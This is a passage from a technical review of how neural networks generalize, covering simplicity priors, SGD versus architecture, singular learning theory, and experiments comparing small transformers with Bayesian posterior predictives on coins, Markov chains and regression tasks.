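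Sampling parameters until a network fits a whole image dataset would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues calculated the posteriors from Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that a calculation requiring infinite width doesn't apply to practical networks. For small Boolean networks, Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with posteriors from direct sampling and again found them similar.

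The evidence from images is less direct. On MNIST and CIFAR10, raising the initial weight scale or adding layers made tanh networks generalize worse. On MNIST, a larger weight scale also shifted the prior toward complex functions, using a different complexity measure based on the density of a network's decision boundaries. This fits the Boolean results, but the experimenters couldn't calculate likelihoods for systems of this size, so they had no predicted posterior to compare with the trained networks.

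### Architecture or optimizer?

Anyone who credits SGD itself with good generalization would have to show that other ways of fitting the data lead to functions that generalize significantly less well, according to the preprint of the Boolean work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023).

Peleg and Hein ran a comparison of this kind using "guess and check", a method from Chiang and colleagues that repeatedly draws random parameters and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Guessing 16 two-way labels at random succeeds on average once in 65,536 tries, and each further label doubles the number of tries needed, so the method is feasible only for tiny training sets. The main comparison used 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, with 2,000 small image classifiers from each method.

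The randomly drawn networks classified 82.8% of test images correctly. SGD reached 83.6% when the initial weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the setup Chiang and colleagues used when they concluded that a network's architecture mostly explains how well it generalizes. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%.

Peleg and Hein explain the gap by what happens after a network first classifies every training example correctly. If the weights start large, the loss is already close to zero at that point, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to some of the examples. With better initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them.

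Their networks used a different neuron function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones. In these networks, multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change any classification. The initial scale therefore had no effect on the prior over functions, and SGD's improvement from 83.6% to 96.3% came entirely from training.

Chance accuracy in this task is 50%. The architecture alone adds about 33 percentage points, and well-initialized SGD adds another 13 or so, which removes almost four fifths of the remaining errors. Making the network wider improved the results of SGD but hardly affected the random networks, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to SGD. Making it deeper hurt SGD and the random networks about equally, which they attribute to the architecture. Their evidence covers only two-class tasks with few examples.

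These results are a reason for some caution about the Boolean experiments. Raising the weight scale changed SGD's starting point as well as the prior, so part of the extra error may have come from training rather than from the prior. The experiments also recorded each function as soon as the network made no training errors. SGD therefore had little time to add a bias of its own, and some of its agreement with random sampling may depend on stopping at that point.

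Theory supports the claim that architecture alone can produce generalization. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose parameters come from a uniform random draw among all those that fit the training data. They prove that if a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can also compute the true function, the error of the random one is at most about

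wdWD / n

after n examples, apart from logarithmic factors and constants. For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and a true function that needs only 3 layers of 10, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about 10 million parameters.

The proof counts the ways of embedding the small network in the large one. An embedding fixes some of the large network's parameters to within a narrow range and leaves many others free, so a function that needs few neurons takes up a very large volume of parameter space. Functions that fit the training data but generalize badly take up much less. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) established a similar result for discrete weights, and Madhow and Wang extended it to continuous weights and to data with some wrong labels.

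The theorem is compatible with Peleg and Hein's results because an upper bound on the error of random networks doesn't rule out that SGD does better. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also cites theoretical and experimental cases in which the optimizer's bias failed to improve generalization.

### Simple in which language?

All these results depend on what "simple" means. They use Lempel-Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which no algorithm can compute in general. Data can have high Lempel-Ziv complexity even when a short program generates it, as with the first million binary digits of π.

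Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction bases prior probabilities directly on program length. In this theory, a universal computer, one that can run any program, reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses, so any given k-bit program has probability 2^−k. The prior probability of a string is the total probability of all the programs whose output begins with it, so strings with short programs get the most weight. People often abbreviate this universal prior to 2^−K, where K is the length of the string's shortest program, although Sterkenburg notes that the two don't correspond exactly.

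The theory is appealing because a predictor that uses this prior eventually predicts well on data from any source that a computer could simulate. Its extra loss has the same kind of fixed limit as that of any other mixture. But no computer can run this predictor. Sterkenburg explains why with a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a computer can produce a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit and never learns the pattern, so a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence can't be computable.

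The choice of programming language causes a separate problem. Translating a program from one universal language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator. This number becomes negligible as a sequence grows, but it can be arbitrarily large, so for any fixed set of data, someone could design a language in which a ridiculous hypothesis can be written as a one-bit program.

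The same freedom could make "networks prefer simple functions" an empty statement. Every predictor favors simple strings under its own matching code, so the statement would be as true of the tanh networks with a weight spread of 8 as of those with a spread of 1. It has content only if the choice of description language does not depend on the network's behavior.

Mingard and colleagues found that their networks favor functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. That measure wasn't designed with neural networks in mind, so the networks could have failed to favor functions it counts as simple. They report similar results with other complexity measures. Sterkenburg, discussing their paper, accepts that the match between the networks' prior and a common type of compression is interesting, but objects to treating that prior as an approximation of "the" universal simplicity prior. Any computable predictor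 counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's under a suitable choice of language, so the comparison doesn't explain why networks do well. It would be more informative to find out which kinds of data this bias suits.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor succeeds. The predictor's guarantee depends on giving every computable source some positive weight, and many different weightings do that.

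### Small weights and short programs

One common training technique does have a proven link to program length. Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step, which favors solutions with a small norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for a certain class of networks, the smallest norm that suffices to compute a function f is determined by the function's Kolmogorov complexity K(f):

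minimum of Σ|θᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The θᵢ are the weights, δ is the spacing between the values a weight can take, and p is any power of at least 1 (p = 2 gives the usual squared norm). ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

The smallest possible nonzero weight has size δ, so each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, and the norm effectively counts nonzero weights. The proof translates between networks and programs in both directions. A program can describe a network with N nonzero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ N bits each, plus a little for their values. A network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are zero, and then run it. Taken at face value, the formula implies that a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 nonzero weights, with each weight's position encoding about 20 bits.

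The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The network is a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly and adds a position to its context at each step, so it can run any program. A network that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't do this.
- The weights have a fixed precision. With unlimited precision, a single weight could hold an unlimited amount of information.
- The network computes the function exactly, and the equivalence holds only in the limit of very complex functions.

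Musat also proved that a network at the global minimum of the loss plus a norm penalty of the right strength compresses the data asymptotically as well as the best two-part code based on program length. This supports the idea that weight decay pushes toward short programs, but the theorem doesn't cover how training proceeds or whether it reaches that minimum.

The result also does not make random weights equivalent to the universal prior. Suppose we draw the weights of such a network independently from the same distribution and make the network ever larger. Musat shows that if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a small norm goes to zero, and that if that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output.

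A prior that fell exponentially with the minimum norm would have infinite total probability, for the same reason as a weak simplicity bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, while a prior of the form β^(−K/log₂ K) falls more slowly than that for any fixed β. To cancel the growth, β would have to be about 1,000 for functions with 1,000-bit programs and about a million for those with million-bit programs. A close match between the smallest norm and the shortest program is therefore compatible with very different priors over functions.

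### The volume around a solution

The random-draw experiments count the parameters that compute exactly the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends the idea to parameters that do nearly as well as a given solution. It describes how a Bayesian posterior divides its weight among regions of parameter space as data accumulate.

Suppose u is a solution, meaning a parameter setting at a local minimum of the expected loss, and U is a small region around it. The weight of the region is the sum, over all the parameters in it, of their prior density times the probability they give to the data. Minus the logarithm of this weight is the region's free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, give Watanabe's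 approximation for large n:

free energy ≈ n × loss(u) + λ log n

The loss is the average log loss on n examples, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) because the logarithms are natural. The number λ is the local learning coefficient.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of parameters near u whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. For small ε, this volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If there is one parameter w and the excess loss is w², the acceptable range has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the minimum is flatter and λ = 1/4. A parameter that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing to λ. With d parameters and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ = d/2, but neural networks have many flat directions, so their coefficients can be much lower than d/2. People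 therefore describe λ as an effective parameter count, although the ordinary count corresponds to 2λ.

The λ log n term comes from this volume. After n examples, a parameter setting whose average loss is 1/n above the best has a total loss one nat above the best, and settings much worse than that contribute little. The volume of settings that still contribute is therefore proportional to (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

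Suppose solution v has a loss 0.01 nats per example lower than solution u, but its λ is higher by 10. The extra complexity of v costs 10 log n, and its better fit saves 0.01n:

| Examples n | Extra complexity cost (nats) | Saving in loss (nats) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 10.0 | u by 59.1 |
| 5,000 | 85.2 | 50.0 | u by 35.2 |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | none |
| 20,000 | 99.0 | 200.0 | v by 101.0 |

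The simpler solution has more posterior weight until n reaches about 9,100, where log(n)/n falls to 0.01/10. The description-length formula gave each hypothesis a fixed complexity penalty. Here the penalty grows slowly with n, because more data require more precise parameters. Halving the loss gap therefore more than doubles the crossover, to about 19,800 examples.

The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including the prior density around each solution. If these terms favored u by another 10 nats, the crossover would move from about 9,100 examples to about 10,200. For small n, the omitted terms can matter more than the ones in the formula.

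The learning coefficient also measures simplicity in a fixed language, the network's own parameters. It is defined only for a network that implements a rule, not for the abstract rule, and two architectures can give the same rule different coefficients. Like the area under a learning curve, it depends on the learner. Researchers must estimate it separately for each trained network. They make small random moves around the solution, using noisy gradient steps with a pull back toward it, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A low average rise indicates a low λ.

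The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but SGD isn't Bayesian inference. In the formula, n is the number of examples, whereas the transitions researchers want to explain happen over training steps, and no theorem converts one into the other. Carroll and colleagues argue that a similar trade-off between loss and complexity governs training, but they say the principle behind it is still unknown. They use the formula only for qualitative predictions, which they checked by estimating λ in transformers trained on regression tasks.

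## How a trained predictor weighs hypotheses within one context

When more than one function fits the training data, the architecture and the optimizer help determine which one a network learns. But if the training data consist of many sequences from many sources, the training loss alone determines how an ideal network would weight hypotheses about the source of a new sequence.

### Why log loss favors the posterior predictive

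Suppose each training sequence has its own source θ, drawn from a prior, as when someone draws a new coin from the bag for every run of tosses. The tokens come from that source's distribution P_θ. The network receives the tokens but no label for the source.

Now take all the training sequences that begin with the same prefix x. Their sources differ, and by Bayes' rule a source θ accounts for a share P(θ | x) of them. The share of these sequences that continue with token b is therefore

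Q_B(b | x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) P_θ(b | x)

which is the posterior predictive. If a network gives the next token the probabilities Q after this prefix, its average log loss on these sequences is

−Σ_b Q_B(b | x) log₂ Q(b | x) = H(Q_B) + KL(Q_B, Q)

H(Q_B) is the entropy of the posterior predictive Q_B. It equals the loss Q_B itself would have, and it does not depend on the network. The KL divergence is the network's extra loss, which is zero only if Q equals Q_B. The training loss averages the sum of these two terms over prefixes, weighted by how often each prefix occurs, so only the posterior predictive reaches the minimum.

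Nobody has to calculate a posterior to train the network, because the frequencies in the training data already reflect it. In the coin puzzle, 63% of the runs that start with eight heads in ten tosses continue with another head.

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) credits Ortega and colleagues (2019) with establishing this equivalence. Müller and colleagues (2022) used it to build prior-data fitted networks, which train on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior and can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed the same idea as an explanation of in-context learning in language models, where the prompt is evidence about a hidden concept behind the text.

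The result assumes unlimited training data, a network that can represent Q_B, and an optimizer that finds the minimum, and real training falls short on all three. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) addresses the second assumption for regression with a Gaussian process prior, where the task is to predict an unknown function's value from noisy observations. It constructs transformer weights for which the error in the predictive mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of attention layers. The construction does not show that training finds these weights.

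A network with a nearly perfect training loss can still predict poorly after rare prefixes. Fewer than one run in a thousand from the bag starts with ten tails, so a network could be badly wrong after ten tails and barely raise its average loss. The loss does not constrain predictions after prefixes that never occur in training.

### Measuring networks against the exact answer

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how close real transformers come to the Bayesian posterior predictive. They designed sources for which they could calculate it numerically, and called this reference informed Bayes. Informed Bayes is given the source family and the prior, but has to infer each sequence's parameters from its tokens. A transformer has to infer the parameters too, and must also learn the family and the prior from its training examples.

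For their simplest sources, they used coins. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins that were equally likely to land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins of every bias. They then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits on the same sequences, and both differences had a standard error of 0.015 bits. So the transformers had learned the different priors they were trained on.

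The other sources were Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities with one row per symbol. The families differ in what connects the rows:

- With known pairs, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values, and the two halves of the pair follow separate chains. A predictor that uses this has to learn two 8-by-8 tables, with 112 free parameters, instead of a 64-by-64 table with 4,032.
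- With hidden pairs, 16 symbols stand for pairs, but the assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. The predictor has to work out which symbols belong together.
- With shared preferences, each row of a 64-symbol table is a distorted version of one underlying distribution. What follows one symbol is then evidence about what follows the others.
- With unrelated rows, the 64 rows have only their degree of concentration in common.

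Small transformers did well when the structure was visible in the symbols. With known pairs, the loss of a two-layer transformer exceeded that of informed Bayes by at most 0.124 bits per token, and four layers reduced the largest gap to under 0.05 bits. Hidden pairs were much harder. The table gives each predictor's extra loss per token after 1,024 tokens, compared with a predictor that has the true parameters:

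| Predictor | Extra loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Informed Bayes | 0.038 |

The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than the Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated, so their loss is no evidence that they had found the pairs. Training on four times as many sequences reduced the gap between a two-layer transformer and informed Bayes only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. The eight-layer transformers trained on that larger number of sequences had a gap of about 0.002 bits, but they were also four times as wide and had nearly 50 times as many parameters, so depth may not explain all of the improvement. Feder and Urbanke suggest that depth matters because a network must first count what follows each symbol, then compare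 the counts to group the symbols, and only then predict. They did not look inside the networks to check this.

Informed Bayes handles the hidden pairs by averaging over all 259,459,200 distinct assignments. No transformer could enumerate them all, so the eight-layer ones must have reached nearly the same predictions some other way. The gap between their predictions and those of informed Bayes was about ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024. At 256 tokens the evidence has narrowed down the assignment but not determined it, which is when the average is hardest to imitate.

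In another experiment the source family was unknown, and each training sequence came from the known-pairs, shared-preferences or unrelated-rows family with equal probability. Informed Bayes then weights the three families' predictions by their posterior probabilities. Not knowing the family adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to its total log loss over the sequence. After four tokens, two-layer transformers were within 0.020 bits of this mixture and four-layer ones within about 0.005. This is a narrow test of family inference, because the detailed comparison covers only predictions made after one and four tokens, when there is little evidence about the family.

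### Outside the training conditions

A low loss on familiar data could have other explanations, so a stronger test is whether a transformer makes the same errors as informed Bayes when the source breaks the assumptions of both.

In one such test, Feder and Urbanke took transformers trained on known pairs and shuffled the 64 symbols, so that the halves of each apparent pair no longer followed separate chains. Informed Bayes has no hypothesis that fits this source. Like the predictor in the coin puzzle that had only fair and 80% coins to choose from, it settles on the best of its wrong hypotheses and goes on paying for the mismatch. In the long run it loses an extra

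H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

bits per token, where U and V are the apparent halves of the current pair, U′ and V′ are those of the next one, and each H is the uncertainty that remains given what follows the bar. The sum is the information that two separate chains cannot use. For sources with fairly concentrated tables, this formula gave a predicted loss of 2.237 bits, and a two-layer transformer's loss after 1,024 tokens was 2.309. Most of the difference arises because 2.237 is a long-run limit. Informed Bayes itself had a loss of 2.299 bits at that point.

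In another test, one or both halves of the pair switched to a new transition table after 256 tokens. Informed Bayes assumes a fixed source, so it treats the old tokens as evidence about the new table and adapts slowly. Its extra loss should be exactly twice as large when both tables change as when one does. After 1,024 tokens, this predicted an extra 0.345 bits for two new tables, and the transformer's figure was 0.350. The doubling alone is weak evidence for Bayesian weighting, since any predictor that handles the two halves separately and in the same way would show it. But the transformer's loss also stayed close to that of informed Bayes before the change, during the jump in loss, and during the recovery.

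Two further tests used sequences from the training family and looked at particular moments in them. When a symbol appears for the first time, the context contains no example of what follows it. If the rows share preferences, informed Bayes can still use the other rows, and after 64 tokens it saved 0.799 bits compared with a uniform guess. An eight-layer transformer saved 0.793 bits. A transformer trained on unrelated rows saved almost nothing, which is correct for that family. Counting how often each symbol has appeared would explain only part of the saving. When the rows were highly concentrated, a predictor based on such counts did 0.21 bits worse than informed Bayes, while the transformer did about 0.01 bits worse.

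The last test measured the value of copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed a symbol before when that symbol comes up again. Copying helps only if the rows differ from one another. Feder and Urbanke compared a transformer trained on ordinary sequences with one trained on shuffled sequences, which could learn symbol frequencies but not copying. When all rows were the same, the ability to copy made predictions slightly worse for both the transformer and informed Bayes. With moderately concentrated rows, it reduced the loss on the prediction after 64 tokens by 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for informed Bayes, though each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.03.

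These results are good evidence that small transformers, trained on fresh sources from a fixed family, behave like the Bayesian predictor for that family even when that predictor's assumptions are wrong. Even a long context does not correct such a network's errors on a source outside its training family. The evidence comes from artificial sources with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke also caution that agreement in loss doesn't show that a network computes a posterior internally.

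### When one hypothesis contains the other

A flexible hypothesis often includes a simpler one as a special case, and when it does, it always fits the data at least as well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, used Markov chains to test which of the two hypotheses a transformer follows. In an order-1 chain, the next symbol depends only on the last one, while in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain whose table ignores the two older symbols.

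Researchers trained a transformer on sequences of 300 tokens with three possible symbols. Half the sequences came from random order-1 tables, where the next symbol's probabilities depend on the current symbol, and half from random order-3 tables, where they depend on the last three symbols. On new order-1 sequences, the transformer's predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current symbol in that sequence. On order-3 sequences, they matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols. So the transformer used the simplest order that was sufficient, rather than always using the more flexible one.

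Bayes' rule explains the preference without any explicit reward for simplicity. The hypothesis "order 3" doesn't specify a table, so the probability it gives to the data is an average over all order-3 tables, known as the marginal likelihood. Most of those tables fit badly, which lowers the average. The resulting penalty is the complexity term from singular learning theory, with a learning coefficient of half the number of free parameters. After T tokens, it comes to ½ log₂ T bits per parameter:

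log₂ P(data | order) ≈ log₂ P(data | best table of that order) − ½ n log₂ T

where n is the number of free parameters. With three symbols, each row has two free parameters. An order-1 table has three rows and an order-3 table has 27, which makes 6 and 54 parameters. Over 400 tokens each parameter costs 4.32 bits, so the 48 extra ones cost the order-3 hypothesis about 207 bits.

That figure is too high, because the approximation holds only for long sequences. It treats all 400 tokens as evidence about every parameter, but each run of three symbols occurs only about 15 times. We can calculate the marginal likelihood exactly by predicting the tokens one at a time. If every possible row is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian prediction adds one to each count, as it did for coins of every bias:

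P(next symbol is b) = (times b has followed this context + 1) / (times the context has occurred + 3)

The penalty then comes from having to learn each row from scratch. On average, learning a row takes about 2.4 bits if its context occurs 15 times, and about 5.3 bits if it occurs 133 times. If all contexts are equally common, the order-3 hypothesis has 27 rows that take about 65 bits in total, and the order-1 hypothesis has three that take about 16. The penalty is therefore about 50 bits, and somewhat less when some contexts are rarer than others. Even a 30-bit penalty would put the odds at about a billion to one in favor of order 1.

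The correction matters for order-3 sequences. A random order-3 table typically predicts about a third of a bit per token better than the best order-1 table, or about 135 bits over 400 tokens. This gain easily exceeds a penalty of 50 bits, and the transformer did use the longer runs. A penalty of 207 bits would usually have favored order 1, even though the extra parameters add roughly 35 bits to the gain by fitting chance patterns.

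Deora and colleagues found a similar preference in a case where the fit was exactly equal. They trained a transformer on linear regression tasks with 10 or 20 input features. In half the tasks, only the first half of the features mattered. When a context from one of these simpler tasks has fewer examples than features, but at least half as many, a rule using all the features and a rule using only the first half can both fit every example exactly. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the simpler rule.

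The preference for the simpler hypothesis disappeared when the training data came only from the complex one. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains still used runs of three symbols when the sequence came from an order-1 chain, and the regression version gave the same result. The Bayesian account implies this, since these networks had no reason to give order 1 extra prior weight. In these experiments, the preference was a prior learned from the training mixture and didn't come from the architecture's bias toward simple functions.

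But training can fail to produce the Bayesian predictor. When Deora and colleagues varied the proportions of the mixture, transformers learned to handle order-1 sequences even when these made up only a tenth of the training data. As the share of order-1 sequences rose, however, the transformers had increasing trouble learning the order-3 statistics and tended to use order-1 statistics instead. The prior can't explain this, because a 9-to-1 prior amounts to only 3.17 bits, much less than the evidence in a few hundred tokens. Larger training batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per step, reduced the problem, so the cause seems to be optimization.

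On order-2 sequences, which never appeared in training, the transformers' predictions were about equally close to the order-2 and order-3 statistics. A Bayesian predictor with only orders 1 and 3 available would treat such a sequence as order 3 once it had enough evidence.

Deora and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained labeled strings of five to seven binary digits. In some prompts, two rules each explained all the labels: copy the first digit, or take the majority of three particular digits. On a final string for which the rules gave different labels, GPT-4 mostly followed the copying rule. When the examples ruled out copying, its answers agreed more with the majority rule.

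The GPT-4 experiment is much weaker evidence than the Markov chain results. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the right posterior for GPT-4, because its training distribution is not public. The experiment used 50 prompts per condition and only one pair of rules, and copying the first digit may be more common in the training data than taking the majority. In the prompts that ruled out copying, every label differed from the first digit, and so did the majority answer for the final string. Flipping the first digit would therefore have scored as well as taking the majority, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 ever adopted the more complex majority rule.

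### Recovering a posterior from generated sequences

All these experiments compare a network's predictions with those of a known reference. Aswadi and colleagues object that different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. After eight heads in ten tosses, the two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.63, as would a predictor that was certain the coin lands heads 63% of the time.

The paper's example is a regression with two coefficients and a single observation. The inputs are (1, 1) and the output is 1, so the data indicate only that the coefficients sum to about 1. One prior favors coefficients of moderate size, and the other allows for coefficients close to zero. Both posteriors have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so both give an average prediction of zero for the new input (1, −1). But the distribution of predictions has a single peak at zero under the first posterior and two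 peaks, one on each side of zero, under the second. Comparing average predictions, as is common in this field, would miss this difference.

They recover the posterior with a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone developed for Bayesian statistics. It needs nothing from the network except its next-token predictions:

1. Give the network a prompt and draw the next token at random from its predicted probabilities.
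2. Add that token to the prompt and repeat, until the sequence is long.
3. Calculate the parameter of interest from the whole sequence. For a coin, this is the fraction of heads.
4. Repeat the process many times from the same prompt and plot the results.

For the two-coin predictor, about 43% of the generated sequences would settle near 80% heads and about 57% near 50% heads. These shares are the posterior probabilities of the two coins. For the predictor that put all its weight on a 63% chance of heads, every sequence would settle near 63%. If the sequences are generated from an empty prompt, the shares give the prior probabilities instead.

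The method works because a Bayesian predictor becomes more confident as it conditions on its own output. If the two-coin predictor generates a head, its probability for the next head rises from 0.63 to 0.66, while the other predictor's does not change. Over a long sequence, these small updates make the two-coin predictor settle on one coin. Predictions therefore contain the posterior, but only when taken together across many possible continuations.

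Aswadi and colleagues first applied the method to a transformer trained on binary sequences with every bias equally likely. From an empty prompt, the transformer generated sequences whose fractions of ones were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, matching the training prior. They then gave it a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the results followed it closely. Since both the prior and the posterior matched, the transformer had learned the prior and was updating it correctly, at least for this prompt.

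The interpretation depends on the generated sequences behaving, at least in the long run, like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, so that the order of the tokens carries no information. This is hard to check. An exact posterior predictive meets the condition, but a trained network only approximates one, and small errors could build up as it takes its own output as input. Large language models have failed a related test. Aswadi and colleagues didn't verify the condition for their networks, but they argue that when the results match a known posterior, the match is enough. When a regression transformer received prompts unlike its training data, the results matched neither reference posterior, and the researchers could not tell whether the transformer had a different posterior or the method had failed.

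### Fitting a mixture of readable hypotheses

Predictive Monte Carlo suits hypotheses that differ in a numerical parameter. When the hypotheses are separate rules, such as "even numbers" and "multiples of 8", another approach is to list candidate rules and find the weighting of them that best reproduces the network's predictions.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this for the number game, a task from cognitive psychology. A hidden program generates numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few of them and judges which others it might generate. The standard Bayesian model has 5,084 hypotheses, each a set of numbers such as the evens, the powers of 2 or an interval. It assumes the program is equally likely to pick any number in its set, so smaller sets that contain all the examples get a higher likelihood.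 After 8, 80 and 48, the likelihood of the 12 multiples of 8 is (50/12)³, or about 72, times that of the 50 even numbers.

Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on 100,000 synthetic games from this model. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model on number sets held out for testing. To break down the predictions for one set of examples, they asked the network about every number x from 1 to 100 and fitted

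P(yes for x) ≈ (1 − γ) × (total weight of the hypotheses that contain x) + γ/2

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and γ allows for some random answers. The fit minimizes the KL divergence between the two sides plus a small penalty on the entropy of the weights. This penalty concentrates the weight on a few hypotheses.

To check the method, they generated examples from known hypotheses and analyzed the network's predictions. Among the mathematical rules, they kept only those that the Bayesian model itself could identify from the examples. The hypothesis with the largest fitted weight was the correct one for 97.1% of these rules. For intervals, it was exactly right in only 1.9% of cases, which they expected because neighboring intervals, such as 20 to 40 and 20 to 41, make almost the same predictions.

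The fitted weights are not always posterior probabilities. Lake and colleagues then trained the network on people's answers in the number game, which moved it away from the Bayesian model. For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior probability of 0.89. The decomposition of the retrained network gave that rule a weight of 0.26, "ending in 8" a weight of 0.24 and "evens" 0.17. The Bayesian model gives "ending in 8" a posterior probability of zero, because 80 doesn't end in 8. That rule gets a weight of 0.24 in the decomposition because the retrained network, like people, outputs yes more often for numbers such as 18 and 28. The weight doesn't show that the network produced those answers by applying Bayes' rule to the list of candidate rules. If the network were using a rule that isn't on the list, the fit would have to express it as a combination of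 rules that are.

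## How training shifts weight between memorizing and generalizing

For the transformers that learned to predict coins and Markov chains, nearly every training sequence came from a new source. Many training sets instead contain a limited number of tasks, each repeated many times. A learner could treat these as the only tasks, which leads to the memorizing predictor, or as a sample from a larger family, which leads to the generalizing predictor.

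### Regression with a limited set of tasks

Much of the later work copies an experiment from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). A task is a list w of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each example has an input x, also eight random numbers, and an output y = w·x + noise, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The experimenters drew M tasks at the start and built every training sequence from one of them, with 16 new examples each time. They trained a transformer to predict each output from the examples before it, minimizing the squared error.

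Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the posterior predictive. For both predictors, this means estimating w from the context and applying the estimate to the new input. The memorizing predictor averages the M seen tasks:

w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here i runs over the seen tasks, j over the examples in the context, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weight pᵢ is the posterior probability of task i when all M tasks start out equally likely. The generalizing predictor has the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior, which gives

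w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs in the context, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians know this as ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a slight pull toward zero.

Suppose each task is a single slope, the noise variance is 0.25, and training used only the slopes −1, 0.5 and 2. The context pairs inputs 1 and 2 with outputs 1.2 and 2.4, which suggests a new slope of 1.2. Ridge regression estimates 1.14. The memorizing predictor gives slope 0.5 a probability of 0.82 and slope 2 a probability of 0.18, so its estimate is 0.77. More examples like these make that estimate worse, because the probability of 0.5, the nearest training slope, approaches 1.

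The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the tasks seen in training, however large M is. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than it could have had. Such networks are common, which raises the question of why training produces them.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained their main transformer on varying numbers of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, it did nearly as well as the memorizing predictor on seen tasks but badly on new ones. With more tasks, its loss on new tasks fell well below the memorizing predictor's and approached that of ridge regression, while its loss on seen tasks rose above the minimum.

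Too little training could explain the transformer's closeness to ridge regression. It saw 128 million sequences in total, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. The experimenters tested this explanation by doubling and quadrupling the number of sequences without adding tasks. The extra data moved the transformer away from ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, as the explanation implies, but closer to it with 32,768 or more. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the direction reverses.

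Near the threshold, the memorizing predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the large number of tasks had not made the two predictors nearly the same. The transformer also didn't seem to be storing blurred versions of the tasks. It outperformed a memorizing predictor in which Raventós and colleagues replaced each task with a Gaussian cloud, even though they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks.

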